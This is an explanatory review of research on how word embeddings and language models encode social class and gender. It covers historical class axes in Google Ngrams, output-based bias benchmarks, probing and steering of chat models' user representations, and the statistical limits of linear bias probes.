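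The results by domain fit this explanation. Kozlowski and colleagues took each pair of items in a domain that respondents had rated significantly differently, and checked whether the Google News vectors put the pair in the same order. Guessing would get 50 percent right. For class, the vectors ordered 96 percent of the pairs correctly for sports, 94 percent for foods and 94 percent for vehicles, but only 61 percent for occupations. For gender, the same vectors ordered 94 percent of the occupation pairs correctly. The affluence axis is therefore least reliable for occupations, the kind of word that studies of bias use most.

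An axis built from a single pair had an average correlation of only 0.2 with the class ratings, and the correlation rose as the researchers added pairs, though by less each time. They also report that pairing the words at random, so that "rich" might go with "impoverished", made the results only marginally worse. This check is weaker than it looks, because the average difference in the formula equals the average of the "rich" words minus the average of the "poor" words, so re-pairing cannot change it. The small drop must come from a step the formula leaves out, such as rescaling each difference.

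For older text, the researchers used 1958 ratings by 30 college students, who scored common words on 20 scales such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. Positions in vectors trained on books from the 1950s agreed with the students' ratings on all 20 scales, and the correlation was above 0.60 for six of them. None of these scales measured class, and the survey from 2016 and 2017 covered only one class axis, affluence. No human ratings therefore support the axes for education, status, cultivation or employment, or the use of any class axis on old books.

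### Class in a century of books

The historical text came from Google Ngrams, which draws on about 6 percent of all books ever published. It lists each five-word string that occurs more than 40 times, with its count for each year. Kozlowski and colleagues trained a separate word2vec model on each decade's strings, from the 1900s to the 1990s, and compared the angles between the axes. To see how much the results depended on particular passages, they also split the text into 20 parts and trained a model on each.

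The relationships between the axes changed surprisingly little in a hundred years. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close together, while employment was almost perpendicular to all three. It leaned slightly away from morality, so words for bosses were a little closer to the immoral end than words for workers. Affluence and status were linked both to that group of three and to employment. These links can be weak, even where the researchers build an argument on them. In one example, the angle between status and cultivation is 85.5 degrees, a cosine of 0.08, and the angle between status and employment is 79.3 degrees, a cosine of 0.19. The first cosine is not far above the roughly 0.05 typical of random directions.

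Education was the exception to this stability. In the 1900s it was only weakly linked to affluence, but by the 1990s it was closer to affluence than any other axis was. To test whether this change merely reflected education's link to cultivation, or refined manners, the researchers predicted the positions of each decade's 50,000 most common words on the affluence axis from their positions on the education and cultivation axes. Among words equally associated with cultivation, those more associated with education tended to be slightly less associated with affluence in the first half of the century, but clearly more associated with it by the 1990s. In census data, the correlation between an occupation's average income and its average schooling also rose in the second half of the century.

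Individual words moved more than the axes did. Words' positions in one decade usually correlated above 0.9 with their positions in the next, but the correlation between the 1900s and the 1990s was only 0.6 to 0.7. At the owner end of the employment axis, "speculator" and "mogul" replaced "earl" and "bishop", and at the worker end, "retirement" and "student" replaced "muscle" and "soldier". Some changes made little sense, such as "patient" becoming one of the strongest markers of workers. The researchers warn against inventing explanations for such results, which may be flukes.

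Affluence leaned slightly towards femininity, although men earned and owned more than women throughout the century. The nouns furthest towards affluence in the 1900s included "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", which were all strongly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that writers associated women with the display of wealth, an idea the economist Thorstein Veblen described in 1899. When they applied the method to articles from sociology journals, affluence leaned towards masculinity in the second half of the century, as sociologists paid more attention to inequality between women and men.

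The link between gender and wealth pointed in opposite directions in the two corpora, although the program and word pairs were nearly the same, so it must depend heavily on the training text. The comparison does not show which books or articles are responsible. Some changes over the century may also have come from a shift in the kinds of books in the collection, a known weakness of Google Ngrams.

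### What the method assumes

A word near the midpoint of a straight class axis may be associated with the middle class, or it may have no association with class at all. "Minivan" and "Tuesday" might both fall there, and their positions wouldn't distinguish the two cases. Class may also not vary along a single line. A move from poverty to modest comfort may not change the same associations as a move from comfort to great wealth, but the axis represents both as steps in the same direction.

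The second assumption is that the chosen pairs capture class. Many of the affluence pairs, such as expensive–inexpensive, plush–threadbare and upscale–squalid, describe things more often than people. This could explain why perfume and jewels score so highly, and why the affluence axis does better on food than on occupations. Other pairs, such as successful–unsuccessful, are only loosely about money. On the employment axis, foreman–laborer and manager–staff contrast people with different levels of authority, although a foreman usually owns no more of the firm than a labourer does.

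Choosing pairs automatically doesn't solve the problem. Kozlowski and colleagues searched all the antonyms in a digital dictionary for the pair that explained the most variation in the vectors, and the result was "steroidal" and "nonsteroidal". They concluded that theory has to guide the choice of pairs.

Axes built from opposites can also overlap for reasons that have little to do with class. The cultivation list includes "polite–rude" and the morality list includes "good–bad". Both pairs contrast praise with criticism, which may be enough to make the two axes point in similar directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found a large overlap of this kind among 32 axes they built in the middle layers of two Llama 3 models, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. The axes matched human ratings well, with correlations from just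 over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Three dimensions, the most important of which ran from good to bad, accounted for more than 45 percent of the variation among the axes in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one, compared with the 9 percent expected if all the axes had been perpendicular.

The overlap affects what the models do. When Kozlowski and Boutyline steered a word along one axis, the model's answers about that word also changed on other axes, by an amount that depended on the cosine between the two axes. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used an existing technique called whitening to force the axes apart in the starting word vectors of Gemma 3 models, and the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent. If class axes overlap with others in the same way, deleting one would also damage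 associations unrelated to class.

The last assumption is that published text represents a culture. Poor people rarely wrote the books that Google scanned, so the class axes mostly reflect how better-off writers saw both rich and poor. Kozlowski and colleagues limit their conclusions to this "literary public". The survey suggests that present-day Americans share some of this public's associations, but the same check can't be made for Americans in 1900.

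### Class in language models

Three later studies tested class associations in transformers. One read the models' representations and two read only their outputs.

In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) trained a linear classifier to separate language models' representations of 25 pleasant words, such as "rainbow", from those of 25 unpleasant ones, such as "vomit". They used the direction that separated the two groups as a pleasantness axis. They then wrote 4,096 phrases that each described a person with twelve adjectives, one from each of twelve opposing pairs. Half the phrases contained "affluent", and the other half were identical except that they contained "destitute" instead. They took the top-layer vector for the final word, "person", and measured its position on the axis.

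In four of the five models, "person" scored as more pleasant when it followed "affluent". The effect size, calculated much as in the Word Embedding Association Test, was 1.10 for GPT-Neo, 0.67 for ALBERT, 0.52 for XLNet and 0.12 for RoBERTa. In T5 it was −0.03, which was not significant. Of the three biases the researchers single out as strongest, class had the second-largest average effect, at 0.48, after 0.60 for cisgender and transgender people. The effect for "male" and "female" differed in direction between models, ranging from 0.27 in ALBERT to −0.93 in T5.

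These figures don't necessarily mean that the models encode contempt for the poor. Destitution is unpleasant, so a vector that incorporates information from the word "destitute" should move towards the unpleasant end even if the training text was full of sympathy for poor people. The test also covers only the extremes of wealth, with one word for each. The comparison of "educated" with "ignorant" has a similar flaw, because "ignorant" is an insult. The researchers chose "ignorant" because "uneducated" is about ten times rarer than "educated".

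Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, asked which groups models associate with poverty. They call their test intrinsic, but it uses the probabilities that models give to words, which are outputs. A typical sentence says that in the property market, a certain group "are often seen as", followed by a blank. The researchers expanded 50 such templates into almost a million sentences by varying the wording and the group, and compared nine words for poor with nine words for rich in the blank:

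poverty ratio = P(poor words) / [P(poor words) + P(rich words)]

A ratio of 0.5 means that the two sets of words are equally likely. The averages for gender were:

| Model | Neutral terms ("these people") | Female terms | Male terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.596 | 0.677 | 0.527 |
| Llama 2 | 0.602 | 0.672 | 0.528 |
| GPT-2 | 0.598 | 0.584 | 0.550 |
| BERT | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.464 |

Falcon and Llama 2, the two largest models, link women to poverty more than they do men. The gap is widest for single words, with a ratio in Falcon of 0.799 for "woman" and 0.465 for "man". Marital status and race make a larger difference than gender. In Falcon the ratio is 0.757 for divorced people and 0.349 for married people, and in Llama 2 it is 0.861 for Latino people and 0.270 for white people. Combining attributes usually widens the differences. For example, Falcon's ratio is 0.867 for "widowed Indigenous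 woman" and 0.238 for "common-law White man". First names have a weaker effect. Falcon's ratio is 0.524 for the names of non-white women and 0.436 for those of white men, compared with 0.677 and 0.341 when the sentence states race and gender.

BERT barely distinguishes between groups, but this may be because it is a weak model rather than a fair one. It was also the worst at choosing relevant words for the blank, such as "wealthy", over irrelevant ones, such as "apple".

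The link between women and poverty does not necessarily contradict the link between women and affluence in old books. The affluence axis includes many words for luxury goods, while every template in this test is about people's finances. A culture that associates women with jewels and men with bank accounts could produce both results.

Arzaghi and colleagues treat 0.5 as the ideal ratio for every group. But "these people", which names no particular group, has a ratio of about 0.6 in three of the models, so 0.5 is not the baseline for those models. This standard also makes accurate associations count as bias. Single mothers have a ratio of 0.871 in Llama 2, and they are poorer than average in many countries. We would need to compare the ratios with actual poverty rates to tell whether the model exaggerates the difference.

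*SocioEval* also examines only outputs, but it tests decisions. Researchers at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety and security products, wrote 40 questions that force a choice between two people of different classes, and posed each one for every pairing of working, middle, upper-middle and upper class. One question asks which of the two should get a job with important clients, based on first impressions of their clothing. Two annotators judged each of the 3,120 answers from 13 models, most of them from 2025.

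The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is one answer in 240, to 33.75 percent for Mistral Small. It also varied by subject: 25.13 percent for lifestyle and living standards, 2.31 percent for education and 0.26 percent for crime. The highest rate the researchers report for a pair of classes, 18.92 percent, was for the upper and upper-middle classes, which are neighbours. The rate for the upper and working classes was 10.58 percent. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that the models showed most bias when the two classes were far apart.

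Refusals explain much of the difference between models, because a refusal counts as unbiased. Anthropic's models declined to choose in more than 80 percent of cases and Mistral's in fewer than 20 percent. A low bias score can therefore mean that post-training taught a model to avoid questions about class, even if its representations still contain class associations. *SocioEval* reports that models gave some biased answers when a prompt hinted at class through a person's occupation or neighbourhood, because these hints didn't trigger a refusal.

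## How chat models represent a user's gender and class

A chat model may infer a user's gender or class from details mentioned in passing. This differs from associating words with each other, since a model can associate "nurse" with women without inferring the gender of a user who asks what nurses earn. To show that a model represents the user's gender, researchers have to separate its representation of the user from its representations of other people and things in the conversation.

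In an early study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on a Llama 2 chat model to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper). A language model had invented the users, writing thousands of conversations in the role of people with each attribute. The probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) then trained a simple classifier on short strings from the conversations' text, without using the chat model, and it was right 92 to 98 percent of the time. The role-played users had made their attributes so obvious that the probes' accuracy could not show whether the chat model had inferred anything.

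Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on conversations in which users state their gender and class, then tested them on conversations in which users mention only a name, a job or a hobby. This checks that the probes have learned more than explicit phrases, because a probe that had only memorised the words "I'm a woman" would be no help in classifying a user who says "I work as a nanny".

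### Learning from users who say who they are

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 2,500 short prompts in which a user states a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor), with all combinations equally common. One begins, "Hi there, I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." The prompts mention other people, such as the neighbour, because a probe could otherwise get a perfect score by detecting the word "rich" anywhere in the text. The researchers also translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages so that the probes would not depend on English words.

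They ran the prompts through four models with public weights: Magistral 24B from the French company Mistral, Qwen3 14B from China's Alibaba, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and OLMo2-1B from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (B stands for billions of weights). At every layer, they recorded the vector at the prompt's last token, which can draw on everything before it, and trained one linear probe per attribute. They kept the layer where the probes did best, which was layer 20 of 40 in Magistral, 33 of 40 in Qwen, and 13 of 16 in OLMo.

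The average AUC over the three attributes was 0.999 for Qwen, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for the much smaller OLMo. In the three larger models, the AUC was above 0.98 for both gender and class, so the probes could reliably detect a class that the user stated. The probes still did well when users only implied their gender ("as a father"), on prompts designed to confuse them ("I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy"), and when several turns of ordinary conversation followed the disclosure.

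### Names, jobs and tastes

Probes could detect gender from first names almost as well as from explicit statements. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the 50 most common female and male names in US census records and wrote 25 introductions for each ("My name's Connor, nice to meet you"). The gender probe for Magistral, trained only on stated gender, separated the female names from the male ones with an AUC of 0.989.

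For occupations they compared the probes' scores with figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They chose 50 jobs, wrote 25 prompts for each, and computed rank correlations between the gender score and the share of women in the job, and between the class score and its hourly wage:

| Model | Gender score and share of women | Class score and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
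| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The correlations in the gender column are similar to the one Caliskan and colleagues found in word vectors, and they also can't show whether the models exaggerate the differences between jobs. The wage correlations are weaker and vary much more between models. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for Qwen's correlation of 0.40, which must be a mistake, because a correlation of that size across 50 occupations gives a p-value of about 0.004.

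The third test reused Kozlowski and colleagues' survey of 59 items and their check on pairs of items, with the probes' scores in place of positions in word vectors. For class, the probes put these percentages of pairs in the same order as people had, where guessing would get 50:

| | Vehicles | Music | Sports | Food | Clothes | Names | Jobs | All class pairs | All gender pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
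| GPT-OSS | 89 | 53 | 71 | 82 | 51 | 65 | 78 | 68 | 80 |
| Magistral | 89 | 84 | 71 | 73 | 83 | 71 | 59 | 74 | 85 |
| Qwen | 56 | 63 | 71 | 91 | 63 | 94 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| OLMo | 72 | 89 | 61 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 72 | 68 | 82 |

(The last two columns pool the categories, using the number of pairs that the published percentages imply.)

All four models did worse on class than on gender. GPT-OSS was close to chance on clothes (21 of 41 pairs right) and music (10 of 19). But Magistral did well on both and OLMo did well on music, so it is possible to tell class from these categories. Qwen was near chance on vehicles, and Magistral and OLMo had their own weak categories. Some of the counts are small. Food has only 11 pairs, so each one is worth nine percentage points.

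Some of the noise comes from the prompts, which contain more than the item being tested. The nanny in one example prepares "healthy meals and snacks for the children", and both meals and children may have gender associations. A prompt about steak praises its "rich, beefy flavor", which could skew a class probe trained on the words "rich" and "poor". Context can also reverse an item's class association. GPT-OSS's class probe placed an SUV above a limousine, possibly because a person who talks about a limousine may be its driver.

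### Why class comes out weaker

The models keep track of a user's class once the user has stated it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had simulated users introduce themselves and then talk about neutral subjects for six rounds. They then measured which description of the user the model assigned the highest probability. For socioeconomic status, this matched the stated status at least 99 percent of the time in all three models tested, but for gender the figure fell to 69 percent in one of them. The weakness must therefore lie in inferring class from indirect cues.

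One likely reason is that the probe learned rich and poor, while survey respondents were asked about working class and upper class. The same mismatch may also have weakened the results for the word vectors. The labour statistics add a third measure, hourly wages. Gender doesn't have this problem, because stated gender, the survey's scale and the share of women in a job all refer to much the same thing. But a poor measure of class can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation with wages ranged from 0.40 to 0.70 across models, even though the wages were the same for every model.

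The training contrast probably matters more. Kozlowski and colleagues needed 42 pairs of opposites to build their affluence axis, and axes built from a single pair agreed poorly with people's ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's labels use only one pair, rich and poor. The older method, using word vectors from Google News, beat every chat model on three categories. It ordered 96 percent of the sports pairs correctly for class, against 71 percent for the best chat model, and also did better on food and vehicles. Jobs were the only category where most of the chat models beat the word vectors, which ordered 61 percent of the pairs correctly. Text clearly contains the link between tennis and money, but a direction learned from people saying they are rich may not capture it.

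Indirect cues may also carry less information about class. Neplenbroek and colleagues ran conversations in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups, rather than describing themselves. The models' representations shifted most for gender and race. This agrees with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's result, although the class cues were crude, and one cue for low status was that the user's friends joke about how lazy the user is. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other, which would require training class probes on several contrasts (wealth, schooling, manners) in the same model.

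### Pushing the model along the direction

To find out whether the directions affect what a model writes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered the models. They added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations at the best layer:

h ← h + α v

where h is the activation vector, v the direction and α the strength. They then asked the model to guess something about the user. For gender, the question was whether the user's first name was Luna or Max. For class, it was whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan, a poor and a mostly rich part of New York. For race, it was whether the user's parents came from Nigeria or France. They asked each question 100 times at each strength, and as α changed, the answers moved from one option to the other.

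The directions are therefore connected to the output, which accurate probes alone could not show. But every question asks the model to guess who the user is, and a direction that affects those guesses might not affect the model's help with a budget. Steering can also push activations much further than any conversation would, so we don't learn whether the shift caused by "I work as a nanny" is large enough to change an answer. In the class question, the South Bronx differs from Manhattan in race as well as income, so if the class and race directions overlap, steering towards "poor" could change the answer partly through race.

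Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to correct how models represent a user's gender. All the models they studied could represent a user as a woman after he had introduced himself as a man and then talked about hobbies stereotyped as female. Adding the probe's direction for the stated gender moved the representation back.

### Advice from models that decline to stereotype

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's best-known result comes from asking GPT-5 which of two jobs suited the user. They used 200 pairs of jobs from WinoBias, a test set of occupations with gender stereotypes. In some runs, the user stated a gender ("As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?"), and GPT-5 refused more than 98 percent of these requests and asked for more information. In other runs, the question left gender out, but the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) included the user's sport,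 in imitation of the memory that ChatGPT keeps between conversations. GPT-5 answered these questions, recommending the stereotypically male job in 82.7 percent of cases for sports that the researchers' probes had scored as male and in 62.5 percent for sports scored as female.

The size of the effect depends on how one reads the paper. The main text describes both figures as shares of stereotypically male jobs, which makes the gap 20 points. A caption describes the results as shares of "stereotypical" recommendations. If that means jobs that match the sport's gender, female sports led to male jobs only 37.5 percent of the time, and the gap is 45 points. The same ambiguity affects the results for GPT-OSS, which did answer when users stated their gender. Its figures were 68.1 percent for men and 61.8 percent for women. If both are shares of male jobs, their margins of error overlap. The paper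 also didn't include a run without a sport, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 leans towards the male jobs anyway, perhaps because many of them pay better.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 represents the user's gender. OpenAI has not released the model's weights, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not read its activations and instead inferred from its answers that it encodes gender implicitly. The model could associate a sport with a job without using gender. For example, it might suggest construction work to someone who lifts weights because both take strength. Researchers could test this in GPT-OSS, whose activations are open, by removing the gender direction and checking whether the sport still affects the advice.

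The split between explicit and indirect questions is older than GPT-5. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests and found almost nothing. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, the model said so 98 percent of the time. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test to prompts. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two names, or "boy" or "girl", next to each. For groups a and b, with stereotypically matching word lists X_a and X_b, the score is

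bias = N(a, X_a) / [N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)] + N(b, X_b) / [N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)] − 1

where N(a, X_a) is the number of words from X_a that the model gave to group a. In one run GPT-4 gave "girl" to five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two arts subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43, on a scale where 1 is a perfect stereotype and 0 is balance. On average, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family showed a consistent bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. They linked women with home, the humanities and powerless words, as expected, but the bias concerning gay people was favourable. None of the 21 was about class.

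The models also made decisions that matched these associations. After writing profiles of a young couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to assign the workshop on weddings to Julia and the one on management to Ben. The forced choice contributes to such results, because it can turn a slight bias into the same answer every time. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, the bias shrank, and GPT-4 answered yes to women studying science 91 percent of the time.

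Bai and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's internal vectors, so they used two of OpenAI's separate embedding models as stand-ins. They found a correlation of 0.36 between the bias in those models' vectors and the bias in GPT-4's word choices. The correlation rose to 0.72 when they averaged over prompts for each stereotype. They state that their work does not explain the mechanism.

Results vary more among newer models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, reran the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without letting the models write out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason first. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.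 The link between gender and careers was among those that fell most. Because reasoning can change the same model's score this much, the test measures how a model answers as much as it measures the associations in its weights.

### The match with OLMo's training text

OLMo is the only one of the four models whose training text is public, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could examine what it was trained on. They extracted passages that mention particular jobs and sports from a random sample of 10 billion tokens, then drew 1,000 passages for each job or sport. GPT-5 labelled the gender of the person doing the job or playing the sport, using pronouns, titles and names, or marked it as unclear. The share of women in these passages correlated with OLMo's gender score at 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports.

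This is more direct than a comparison with labour statistics, because it uses the text that the model learned from. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti nonetheless say that their results "do not establish causation". When they repeated the count on Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, the shares of women also matched the gender scores of Magistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Any large sample of web text seems to contain roughly the same shares, which in turn resemble those in the workforce. A correlation can't show which of several similar sources produced a model's scores, or which documents matter.

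The labels may also be biased, because GPT-5 may have the same associations that the study is investigating and might label a nurse as female with little evidence. A human annotator agreed with it closely on 250 passages, but people share the stereotype. There is no equivalent count for class, because few passages indicate whether a plumber is rich, whereas a pronoun is enough to identify the plumber's gender.

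### Why one study reads names well and another doesn't

Two studies found it much harder to read a person's gender from a first name than another study's AUC of 0.989 suggests.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested four models of up to 8 billion weights with 470 first names, including rare ones and some that both women and men have. They built a gender direction as Bolukbasi and colleagues had, using nine of the same ten word pairs. They dropped Mary–John because a direction built from names would have an unfair advantage in classifying names. A classifier given only a name's position along this direction correctly predicted the name's usual gender for 68 to 81 percent of names, depending on the model. It did about as well when given the name's whole vector.

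Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I", and the other avoided them. Requests in the first style tended to get plainer and less formal replies. The researchers also added "Sign off as", followed by a common female or male name, but this had no significant effect on the replies. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, a probe could identify the style with 98.8 percent accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7 percent.

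| | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | An and colleagues | Van Koevering and Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50 most common female and male | 470, some rare or ambiguous | 10 most common female and male |
| Where the name appears | user's introduction | Wikipedia sentences | instruction at the end of a request |
| Vector used | last token of the prompt | the name itself, averaged over sentences | average over the whole prompt |
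| Classifier trained on | users stating their gender | other names | requests with sign-off names |
| Result | AUC of 0.989 (Magistral) | 68–81% correct | 71.7% correct |

The scores are not on the same scale, because accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on where the cut-off is set. The choice of names also affects the scores. An and colleagues counted a name as female if more than half the people who have it are women, so some of their names have no clear gender, and a model will have seen the rare ones less often. Their classifiers also learned from only about 330 names, each represented by a vector of thousands of numbers.

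Averaging probably explains the 71.7 percent result. A transformer reads from left to right, so a name at the end of a request can't affect the vectors before it. If only the name's own vector changes in a 50-token request, the average moves by a fiftieth of that change, which differences between requests easily hide. Phrasing, by contrast, affects tokens throughout the request. Twenty names recur across about two thousand samples, so the probe could have memorized them unless the researchers kept each name out of either training or testing. Its poor performance despite this repetition is better evidence of the limits of averaging than of whether the model associates the name Mary with women.

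Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat phrasing as a proxy for gender, because the style and the name were both easiest to read at the same layer. But they also describe the two as lying in nearly perpendicular parts of that layer's space, which counts against a shared mechanism. The 98.8 percent result isn't evidence of gender recognition either, since GPT-4 had inserted the hedges and tag questions and a probe only had to detect them. Van Koevering and Field found no effect from names, but they measured properties such as length and readability, which a signature is unlikely to affect. Names did make a difference in another task. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave GPT-OSS a user's first name and asked for a sport to take up, it suggested dance and zumba twice as often for female names, and powerlifting and taekwondo more than twice as often for male ones.

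An and colleagues came closest to connecting a name's representation to a decision. They first showed that the representation changes with context. When a prompt mentions a name, then a job, then the name again, the second mention lies further towards the female side after "nurse" and further towards the male side after a male-dominated job. Ambiguous names generally shift the most. They then inserted the 470 names into biographies and asked the models for the person's occupation. Llama 3.1 recognised pastors more often when they had male names and dietitians more often when they had female ones. For each of 28 occupations, they also measured how strongly a name's position on the gender line was linked to the probability of the right answer. Across occupations, this internal measure had a rank correlation with the bias of 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral. It failed to detect real biases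 for some jobs, including nurse and journalist, and indicated biases that did not exist for others, including physician and accountant. None of this work covered class, although it centred on occupation.

### Real users

In most of these experiments, users say who they are or mention one telling detail, which real people do less often. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured how often models identify a user as Black when asked. Llama 3.1 identified the user as Black 99.4 percent of the time when the user had said so, at most 11.2 percent when it had only a name, and less than 2 percent when it had only an earlier conversation.

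In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma and Llama models to predict users' gender and education. They used more than 34,000 conversations by paid participants who had described themselves in a questionnaire, and kept each participant's conversations in the same data split so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a person. Most probes did slightly better than guessing in some layers. The best scored about 70 out of 100 on balanced two-way choices. The researchers also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess directly. It scored 58.6 for gender, compared with 49.8 for always naming the largest group. For education, the attribute closest to class among those it guessed, it scored 33.0, no better than choosing at random.

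Neplenbroek and colleagues ended each conversation with a question about what salary to ask for. Average answers for different demographic groups differed by at most $571, while answers after individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The subject of the conversation was the best predictor of the recommended salary. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or looking for work.

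They conclude that topics, not inferences about the user, drive most of the differences. The evidence supports this fairly well for gender, but the conclusion is less clear for class because the questionnaires didn't ask about wealth and nobody trained a rich–poor probe on these conversations. In the dataset with the luxury-travel result, the researchers gave most participants their opening question, so the topic is little evidence of how rich they were. But a model that assumed they were rich because of the question would also have recommended a higher salary.

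## What a bias probe can and cannot show

Linear probes recognised a user's stated gender almost perfectly, but on real people's conversations they did only slightly better than guessing. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show that these scores alone cannot establish whether a model's gender associations are strong or weak. A probe's AUC depends on the model, how many of the test texts mention gender, and how many texts there are.

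### A perfect score from one word

Hai and Li wrote 340 contexts, such as "The … works as a nurse", about 44 occupations, 20 character traits and 20 activities. They completed each one with a male word and again with its female counterpart, using eight pairs such as man–woman, father–mother and uncle–aunt. They made similar sets for race, religion and age, but none for class. They ran the sentences through BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, averaged each sentence's vectors at a middle layer, and trained a linear probe to tell the two groups apart. No context appeared in both training and testing.

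The AUC was 1.000 for all six models and all four attributes. A program that searched the sentences for "man", "woman" and the other fourteen gendered words would have scored 1.000 too. A probe can separate "he is a doctor" from "she is a doctor" just by detecting the pronoun, and a pronoun's gender is part of its meaning.

Stereotypes could not have helped the probe. Every occupation appeared equally often with male and female words, so the word "nurse" did not help predict a sentence's label. A model that did not associate nurses with women could produce the same perfect score, as long as its vectors distinguished "man" from "woman".

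### Why the score falls when few texts mention gender

Much ordinary text contains no gender marker. To imitate such text, Hai and Li added neutral sentences that used "person" or "individual" instead of the gendered word, and labelled them male or female at random. When only 30 percent of the 300 sentences contained a marker, the AUC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

They derived a formula for the best AUC that any probe could reach, based on two quantities. The marked share, α, is the proportion of texts that contain a marker. The separation, s, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the male and female marked texts along the direction that best separates them. The formula assumes that scores within each group follow a bell curve and that neutral texts lie halfway between the two groups.

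AUC compares a random text from each group. Both texts contain a marker with probability α². Their average scores then differ by s, and because the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With probability 2α(1 − α), only one text contains a marker, and the gap shrinks to s/2. With probability (1 − α)², neither does, and the probe has to guess. Adding the three cases gives

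AUC_max = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

If the groups are very well separated, both values of Φ are close to 1. With 30 percent of the texts marked, the ceiling is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or 0.755. Here are some other values:

| Marked share | s = 1 | s = 4 | very large s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.527 | 0.581 | 0.595 |
| 30% | 0.581 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| 100% | 0.760 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

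A model that separates the groups strongly can have an AUC of 0.581 on text that seldom mentions gender, and a model that separates them weakly can have the same AUC on text that mentions gender more often. The AUC alone therefore doesn't show how strongly a model separates the groups.

These are the results for gender:

| Model | AUC, all marked | Estimated separation | AUC, 30% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
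| GPT-2 Small | 1.000 | 10.4 | 0.699 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.000 | 14.2 | 0.702 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.000 | 16.4 | 0.691 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.000 | 18.7 | 0.715 |
| BERT-base | 1.000 | 13.3 | 0.671 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.000 | 8.3 | 0.686 |

The scores in the last column are 0.04 to 0.08 below the 0.755 ceiling, which makes sense for probes trained on only about 90 marked sentences. Hai and Li also varied the marked share in nine steps and predicted each curve from the separation alone, with a typical error of 0.015 and a largest error of 0.048.

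The perfect scores don't show the large differences between models, because any separation above about 4 gives an AUC close to 1. The separations also depend on the wording of the sentences. When Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase them, most separations fell by about half. Qwen's gender separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8, but its AUC fell only to 0.984.

### When finding nothing means nothing

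The AUC of a probe that guesses at random will differ from 0.5 by chance on any one test. If the test has n held-out texts (texts the probe did not train on), half from each group, the AUC's standard deviation is about 1/√(3n). For 100 texts that is 0.058, so random guessing could easily produce an AUC of 0.55.

Hai and Li used this to work out the smallest marked share at which an auditor could reliably detect a signal. For small separations, it is approximately

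α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s √n)

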